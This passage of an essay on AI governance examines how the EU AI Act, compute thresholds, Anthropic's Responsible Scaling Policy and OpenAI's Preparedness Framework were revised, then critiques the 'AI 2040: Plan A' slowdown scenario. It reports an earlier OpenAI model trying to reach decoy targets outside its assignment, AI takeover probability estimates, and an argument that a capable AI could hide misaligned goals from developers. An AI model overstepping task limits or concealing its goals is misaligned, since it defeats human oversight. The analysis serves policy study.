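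Harms that nobody can undo are the hardest case for adaptive governance, because it relies on learning from mistakes. The first members of the Montreal Protocol could set too weak a limit in 1987 and tighten it later, since the ozone layer was thinning over decades. A regulator who wrongly lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern thought that rules should guard against unlikely disasters even at some short-term sacrifice, and here that means starting with a strict rule and relaxing it as evidence comes in. But outside researchers would lose access to models that may turn out to be harmless, and a ban can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Regulators could reduce these problems by first giving vetted researchers access on secure computers and withdrawing it if the tests go badly.

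## AI laws and company commitments after their premises changed

Few AI rules have triggers, prepared responses and scheduled reviews, but legislators and companies have had to revise several rules anyway. Four cases are far enough along to examine: the EU's AI Act, the American threshold for computing power, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In each case the drafters wrote down their expectations, so we can see which expectations failed and what happened to the protections that depended on them.

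People who revise a rule usually call the change learning, and their critics usually call it a retreat. Three questions help to distinguish learning from retreat: whether the original text provided for this kind of change, whether the revisers based it on something they had learned since, and whether the new version protects people from the same danger at least as well as the old one promised to. A revision is learning if the answer to all three is yes, and a retreat if the answer to the third is no. A retreat may still be the right decision, because the original promise may have been a mistake.

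### The EU AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Most other AI would face few duties or none.

This scheme assumed that a company knows what its AI system is for. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants can test whether the software treats women unfairly, but a firm that sells a general-purpose model can't test every use its customers will find, because the same model can write a poem, write a computer program or assess a job applicant. The draft let the Commission add new high-risk uses later, but only within areas already on its list, and the Commission had not planned for models with no particular use.

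The EU's 2021 draft AI law did not anticipate systems like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, but national governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021. Six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a version of the law that covered general-purpose AI but left most of the details to the Commission. The European Parliament added duties for the companies behind such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued for codes of conduct instead, and negotiators reached a compromise that December.

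The final Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models. Nearly all providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can dispute this presumption, and the Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the same category.

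These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Legislators kept the original scheme for uses and added a second one for models. They could do this fairly easily because the law happened to still be a draft. If they had passed the 2021 text within a year, they would have needed a new law to cover ChatGPT.

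Another assumption failed after the Act became law. Many of its high-risk duties are broad, such as the duty to make a system suitably accurate. Companies were supposed to learn what these duties require from technical standards, which European standards bodies would finish before the duties were due to begin in August 2026. The standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties, and an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, days before the deadline. It moved the duties for listed uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

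The duties remained in place, and so did the timetable for general-purpose models. But job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection from biased hiring systems. Companies that prepared early paid for work their rivals could put off, and may be slower to prepare next time.

Enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet wouldn't have been much better, but legislators could have kept the original date for the duties that depend least on standards, such as registering a high-risk system in a public database.

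### Counting computing power

The EU's figure of 10^25 is the total number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. Regulators liked this measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. The threshold also spares small firms and universities, since training on that scale costs tens of millions of dollars. Models trained with more computing power had also tended to be more capable.

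Regulators didn't have to believe that the number measured danger itself. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to learn from it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

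It is still well below the American threshold of 10^26, which President Biden set in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Companies that trained a model above this level had to tell the federal government about their plans, their protection of the model's weights and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order allowed the Commerce Department to update these figures.

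The order's political assumption, that presidents would keep it in force, failed first. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He argued that the Biden administration's AI policies held back innovation, not that the threshold was in the wrong place or that a better measure existed. Companies no longer had to make the reports, and the federal government lost its legal right to early warning of very large training runs.

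The technical assumption was also weakening. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so letting it write 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500 uses about a hundred times as much computing power. On hard problems, this often improves the answer. But the threshold covers only the computing power used in training, which stays the same.

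In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training that underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A company can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with much less computing power.

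Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warned that rules based on training compute could become much less effective if companies made more of their progress by using more computing power when running models. Training-compute thresholds are still of some use, because companies generally still train their best models on a very large scale. But they can miss a model like R1, and they will cover more ordinary models every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about a year and a half.

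The computing threshold in Biden's order has outlasted the order itself, even though the assumption behind it is weaker than when he signed it. Later laws mostly kept the number and added to it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. California also counts the computing power used to modify a model after its first training, and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU lets the Commission consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of business users. None of these laws counts the computing power customers use to run a model.

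### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's policy relied on assumptions about its tests, its rivals and governments. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its own models at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights from criminals and have expert testers check that they could not get seriously dangerous help from the model.

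Anthropic committed to pausing training if the safeguards weren't ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic built in a safety margin. It would test a model each time the model's effective computing power, a measure that allows for better training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the level the company considered dangerous. At worst, a model would fall just short of the warning level in one test and reach almost four times that level by the next. It would then be at about two-thirds of the danger level (4 ÷ 6), so Anthropic could still stop in time.

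The arithmetic works only if researchers know how far each test is from the danger. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin and that it couldn't confidently predict a margin with its methods. It removed the figure from the policy in October 2024. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because its teams had been rushing. The three-day delay hardly matters, and the reason for the longer interval is plausible, but testing less often can also delay a warning.

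In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another commitment, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Its stated reason was that capabilities don't fall neatly into levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and that month it also put its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company at the time for abandoning an earlier commitment just as a model reached the new level.

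### Why Anthropic changed its mind

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it listed four hopes behind the original. It had hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and that rival companies would copy it. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade others that the danger was real, and that governments would help by the time a model needed safeguards too demanding for one company.

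The first two hopes largely came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. California, New York and the EU now require such frameworks.

The third hope failed because it was much harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials end.

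The company had switched on the ASL-3 safeguards anyway as a precaution. But it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

Governments didn't do what Anthropic had hoped either. The company found that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress in Washington. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND researchers had concluded that nobody could yet meet their highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. They also concluded that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to meet it.

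Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own, perhaps for years. This gave everyone a strong motive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

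That is a good argument against letting a company decide whether it has triggered its own pause, but a weaker one against the pause itself, because Anthropic could have given the decision to outsiders. Karnofsky would probably reply that a lone pause was a bad idea whoever ordered it, since less careful rivals would carry on and most people would see it as a false alarm.

### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

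Anthropic divided the policy into commitments it will keep regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards as commitments. Many people had understood the old policy to require protecting future models against theft by most state hackers, but that protection is now only a recommendation.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations:

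- It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the leading company is at most two months ahead, so this may never apply.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then match their safeguards before going further. But if every company adopted this rule, each could wait for the others to go first.

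Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and publicly grade its progress on them. By April 2026, it had met two of these goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them succeed.

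Anthropic has slightly strengthened its governance since February. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

Thresholds are still hard to interpret under the new policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had reworded the threshold for automated AI research twice. According to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly be responsible for much of that speedup. Steady or slowing progress doesn't meet this second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

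METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is just below a doubling, and its margin of error includes values above and below that threshold. METR compared benchmark scores with the company's earlier pace, and Anthropic might reasonably prefer another measure or baseline. But Anthropic cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason for the rewrite.

### Whether it had been a commitment

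Critics think if a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, it hasn't promised anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy bound it so that it couldn't back out later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for saying the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions for pausing were clear, and that he never claimed they wouldn't change.

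Habryka and Zvi don't think that Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it. He still wants the company to face consequences for breaking its word, because people had relied on it. Some critics had criticized Anthropic less because of the policy, and other people had apparently taken jobs there because of it. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true, but has seen few specific examples.

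Anthropic's policy always had an update procedure, as its defenders can fairly point out. One good reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that readers expected the company to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure. The escape clauses were also narrower than the change. In 2023, Anthropic had imagined loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In 2024, it widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, if the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. In February 2026, it invoked neither clause, and wrote instead that the situation it feared, in which careful companies fall behind careless ones, hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

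As Anthropic itself said, it changed the promise before it had to keep it, and Karnofsky thinks that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. But that moment may have been close. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Crossing the lower one would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, rather than an automatic pause. The company published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 anyway, so this change had less effect than its timing suggests.

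The old policy had results, whether or not it was a commitment. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as hard to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. That required new classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave someone the standing to insist that they do it.

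This is close to the evidence Wildavsky asked for. It comes from a person defending his own work, though he says he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky says that part worked because the classifiers were a difficult goal that staff could reach. Stopping the best state hackers within two years wasn't achievable, so people either considered desperate gambles or made small improvements and hoped that the deadline wouldn't come. He compares this to how people run faster when trying to beat their own best time than when trying to beat the world record. But a company that sets only goals it can reach may leave out the safeguards that matter most.

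### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's case is different because the danger arrived roughly as its plan described. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The April 2025 version also called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

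OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

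The framework's assumption about timing failed. The framework works smoothly if the safeguards for a level are ready before a model reaches that level, but some weren't. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that Astra's test results and a security incident involving the company's systems had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. According to National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*, the company paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring.

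OpenAI paused, at some sacrifice, as a reader of the framework would have expected. Because the plan existed, staff didn't have to argue first about whether a dangerous model needs protection before release. But the pause was short and covered only part of the company's training, and Astra was on general release 27 days after the first warning.

The company's test results give some reason for that speed. In tests with difficult tasks, Astra kept to its assignment, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests run without the usual safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with prohibited cyber requests, it refused 91.5% of them, while the earlier model refused 59%.

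The model still didn't refuse about one request in 12. OpenAI had other protections, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

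Whether OpenAI complied depends on what "sufficiently" means, and its own executives decide that. A group of them recommends which safeguards a model needs. Outsiders can check that the company announced the level, paused some training and restricted some functions, but they can't easily tell whether the remaining risk was small enough, because the framework sets no numerical limit.

Astra also exposed a gap in Anthropic's rewritten policy. The old policy had listed cyber operations among the capabilities to assess, but version 3.0 left them out. The company gave no reason, and Williams and Freund guess that it had come to think cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, cybersecurity was the first field in which an OpenAI model reached the top level.

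### Learning or retreat

By the three tests, the revisions come out differently:

| Change | Did the text provide for it? | Did new evidence support it? | Was protection at least equal? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No, but it was still a draft | Yes | Yes | Learning |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | No | Yes, the standards were late | No, for 12 to 16 months | Temporary retreat |
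| End of the American reporting duty | No, only for new thresholds | No | No | Retreat |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | In part | Yes | For current models, but not future ones | Retreat on pausing, learning on reporting |
| OpenAI's response to Astra | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Use of the plan, not a revision |

The judgement on Anthropic is the most open to dispute, because it compares the new policy with what the old one promised. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the company gave up a promise it wouldn't have kept, and the Risk Reports are a net gain. They came to see the new policy more favourably for roughly this reason, and think honesty about limits is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

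That would be a fair way to judge a private plan, but other people had changed their behaviour because of Anthropic's promise, so they lost something even if the company would never have paused. The promise also put pressure on Anthropic that a Risk Report doesn't. As Williams and Freund say, releasing a model without adequate safeguards under the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits high risk and defends the release will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

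The first test is also too easy if any update clause counts. Nearly every policy has one, so a company could pass by reserving the right to change anything. A more informative test is whether the text specified when a protection could change and what would replace it. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause did fairly well on this test, because using it would have required the company to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 calls for something similar in a Risk Report if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model.

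Advance notice would make such changes easier to judge. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish a weaker version on the day it takes effect. If it had to publish changes six months ahead, employees, customers and legislators could respond while the old promise still applied. Anthropic would lose some flexibility, so it might reasonably ask for an emergency exception, with somebody outside the company deciding what counts as an emergency.

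## A detailed scenario plan and its critics

Companies and legislators usually intend to carry out their plans, but the AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to carry out *AI 2040: Plan A* as written. According to 80,000 Hours, the project puts the chance that the plan, or something like it, happens at 5–20%. If the chance is 10%, governments are nine times as likely to ignore the plan or adopt only parts of it as to adopt it in full, so what it achieves in those cases counts nine times as heavily in judging its value.

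### Four principles and a deal

Six people wrote the 90-page scenario, which came out on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, rather than Kokotajlo, had the final say on its content, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to it. In the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence around 2030, but in 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, admit each other's inspectors and pause the training of new models while engineers install devices that can detect secret training. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

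- Buy time: governments forbid companies to let AI systems speed up AI research without limit.
- Total research transparency: companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Diffuse AI broadly: companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no company or government has a monopoly.
- Reversibility: if the deal breaks down, governments can destroy the data centres built since it began.

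In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and companies stop there. Researchers then use monitoring, adversarial tests and studies of the models' inner workings to find out whether people can trust the models with more control. People begin to hand over that control in 2040.

### What has to go right

The plan's timeline has to leave enough time for a deal. When the project began, Larsen gave roughly even odds that companies would automate AI research by 2030. Kokotajlo expects it sooner, and his forecast implies about even odds that a deal in 2029 would come too late.

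The president also has to want a deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that this assumes American politicians will, by 2028, see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem and resist the simpler and probably more popular idea of taking over the AI companies.

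China has to agree as well. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it shares many of America's fears and is behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to put Washington off. The concessions are large. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites figures from the plan in which the American share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

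Finally, inspectors have to be able to verify the deal for more than a decade. According to Alexander, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need over ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Engineers haven't finished the verification devices, though he thinks they could in one to two years. Arms control offers mixed evidence on how long such a deal would last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

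None of these four assumptions is absurd by itself. But if each had an independent 60% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 13%, which is within the group's own range.

### The alternatives, and a change of mind

The scenario also describes what else America might do in 2029. Hamamoto reports the group's estimates for each course:

| Plan | What America does | Chance that AI systems don't seize control | Chance that it happens |
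|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Joins a worldwide halt to frontier development | No estimate | No separate estimate |

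The 3–15% estimate for Plan A is lower than the 5–20% given in the 80,000 Hours interview, perhaps because the higher range includes similar plans. Eli Lifland made the safety estimates. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and is confident only that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

That conclusion depends partly on the risk of an AI takeover under Plan C, which Larsen and Kokotajlo put at about 70% and Ryan Greenblatt, another of the six, puts at about 20%. Plan A would be a huge improvement if Larsen and Kokotajlo are right, but perhaps only a small one if Greenblatt is. The group thinks Plan S, a total halt, might even be better than Plan A, but expects the halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then.

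By early August, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare. He had presumably raised it, since he told his interviewer he was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for governments to be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the request.

He also had a possible regret about the order of events in the story, where nothing important happens until America makes a deal with China. He now thinks that domestic rules might be easier to pass, and that China would be more likely to join a scheme America had already begun. Two days after that interview, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. As Hamamoto describes them, the options include a temporary pause, a cap on the risk that outside assessors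 would accept, and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Another would make companies spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety work they share with outsiders.

Starting at home makes the plan less fragile, because the first stage no longer needs China's consent. But the plan now assumes that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones. Kokotajlo believes this because Chinese progress relies heavily on American work, but if the American lead is only a few months, a pause longer than that could erase it.

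The group had spent a year on the scenario and had discussed a domestic-first version in a supplement, but it still built the main story around the less realistic order.

### Writing a story to test a policy

The group writes stories as part of a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what would happen next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

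The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in 2025, uses a detailed scenario to test laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In the scenario, an American company has a powerful model that it isn't sure it can trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can keep using the model and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't solve this problem. Supporters can reply that they wanted the law to address a different danger, such as misuse by criminals, and then both sides at least know which danger they disagree about.

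The best evidence for scenario scrutiny comes from Plan A. The group wanted America and China to agree on a pause before AI could outdo the best human programmers. While writing that part, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. It therefore added, earlier in the scenario, a crash programme to build the technology, and changed what it wanted people to work on now.

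This is the kind of specific result Wildavsky asked for, but it is modest. The group was reporting on its own method, and other researchers had found the same gap without writing a story. For example, Yonadav Shavit had worked out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) how inspectors might use chips to detect secret training, and what engineers would still have to build. The story seems to have changed the group's priorities more than it added to what the field knew. That can still be very useful, since people often know about a problem for years before they work on it.

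The method doesn't always produce clear advice. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh traced the effects of near-term policies and found the subject confusing, with two exceptions.

Writing a detailed scenario can also make writers too confident. The group acknowledges that people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail, and that a writer can gloss over a confusing step without noticing. One reader objected to the assumption that governments follow their interests, and thought a personal insult on television could shift American policy more than any change in incentives.

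Plan A has another weakness as a test, which is that it doesn't test how the American government would behave. The story can show what might go wrong after a president chooses a deal, but little about whether a president would choose one.

### Letting other people play the parts

In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments, the companies and sometimes the AI systems, instead of one writer controlling every character, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. The AI Futures Project finds these games useful because each player pursues the aims of one role. If a plan relies on a rival being unusually generous, the person playing the rival will probably notice.

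*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams run governments and technology companies over several imaginary years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

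RAND's games are about crises that last hours or days. *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes one in which players act as senior American officials during a cyberattack that could be the work of a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system that nobody controls. The right response depended heavily on who or what was behind the attack, so one lesson was that governments need a way to identify the source quickly. Plan A would need an agreement that lasts over a decade and officials who can recognise cheating within days, and these games suggest that neither would be easy to achieve.

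The games don't show how likely either failure is. Facilitators choose the starting position and judge whether an action succeeds, so a fragile agreement may partly reflect what the facilitators expected. Players also don't answer to voters or shareholders, and their careers aren't at stake. Even with RAND's 52 games, no published study seems to have checked whether people who played an AI game later made better decisions than people who hadn't.

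A trial wouldn't be very expensive. Researchers could randomly assign 60 officials to play a game or to spend the same time reading a briefing. A month later, all 60 would face a different simulated emergency, and judges who didn't know who had played the game would score their decisions. This would be better evidence than asking players whether they learned something, though it wouldn't show how they'd do in a real emergency.

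### Whether the plan leaves room for trial and error

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, agrees with Kokotajlo that people should prepare and then improvise, but he thinks Plan A fixes too much in advance. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticism at length. Governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, he argues, whereas Plan A is closer to a step-by-step guide for the whole economy. In his view, it recommends drastic measures based on many disputed assumptions about how fast AI will spread and how much growth it will produce. He would rather rely on the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons.

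The group replied that delay makes trial and error possible. Under the other plans, companies might have a few months at most to try out safety methods before AI systems took over the work. Under Plan A they would have about ten years, and outsiders could learn from their mistakes because companies would publish their research.

Krier and the group are talking about different trials. Ten years would give researchers more chances to make AI safe. But governments would get very few attempts at the deal, and some of it is hard to undo, since nobody can withdraw an algorithm once companies have published it. One commenter on the group's reply similarly argued that mandatory transparency may help policymakers adjust later but is a very big change to make at the start.

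They disagree mainly about whether mistakes will be visible in time. Krier says that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that researchers would know far less today if they had paused at GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some failures may stay hidden, because a capable AI system could realise that its goals differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needed to. If he is right, Lindblom's method of muddling through lacks the feedback it depends on. Hidden failures are a problem for Plan A too, because ten years of good behaviour would prove little unless researchers had also found a way to detect deception.

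Krier also worries that a repressive government could abuse the means to watch data centres and shut down training. The group thinks that American presidents already have comparable powers, and that publishing research would let everyone see what only the government can see now. Another commenter answered that a president who uses those powers today uses up political capital and may lose in court. That difference is real, and the risk of abuse could outlast the plan, because the monitoring equipment would remain if the deal collapsed.

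*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the deal has no decision procedures. The plan has a lot of detail on how America and China would make their computing power visible to each other, but much less on how they would decide what to allow. A member of the group responded that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that governments would have to handle many questions case by case. Leaving some of the hardest decisions to be improvised weakens Krier's charge that Plan A fixes everything in advance, but it also means that much of the coordination is still missing.

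### Which parts the group wants

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, thinks readers can't tell which parts of the story the group wants and which it included for realism. His main example is the title. In the story, people hand control to AI systems in 2040, but readers don't know whether the group considers this the best outcome, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one people would most easily be persuaded to accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and advised the group to remove every date after the deal.

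Alexander's account partly supports this criticism. He says the scenario has AI systems start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the systems needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. A reader who remembers only the title will think the group recommends 2040.

The distinction matters most after an assumption has failed, when someone has to choose which parts to keep. The plan puts American data centres in Mongolia because America and China don't trust each other. If the two countries came to trust each other, officials could drop that part without losing anything. Officials would probably want to keep the part about publishing research, which the group values for several other reasons.

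The group wrote a supplement about its assumptions partly to make this clearer, but it thinks the problem comes with the scenario format. It could at least have labeled each major event as a recommendation, a prediction, or a concession to politics.

### If the slowdown collapses

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, supports the basic idea of slowing down but thinks the plan could make a later race more dangerous. Plan A holds back software while companies keep building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, the companies would have far more computing power for an intelligence explosion than they would have had without it.

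Forethought's figures come from the plan and its supplements. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in computing power)

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so by 2033 the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast. By 2040 it would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The multiplier of five is only an estimate, but even if each tenfold increase tripled the speed, the explosion would take less than five days in 2040.

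How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the plan could greatly increase the danger.

The group designed the fourth principle to deal with this problem. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within America's. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres, giving both a reason to keep the deal. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that at least one other critic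 shares Davidson's worry.

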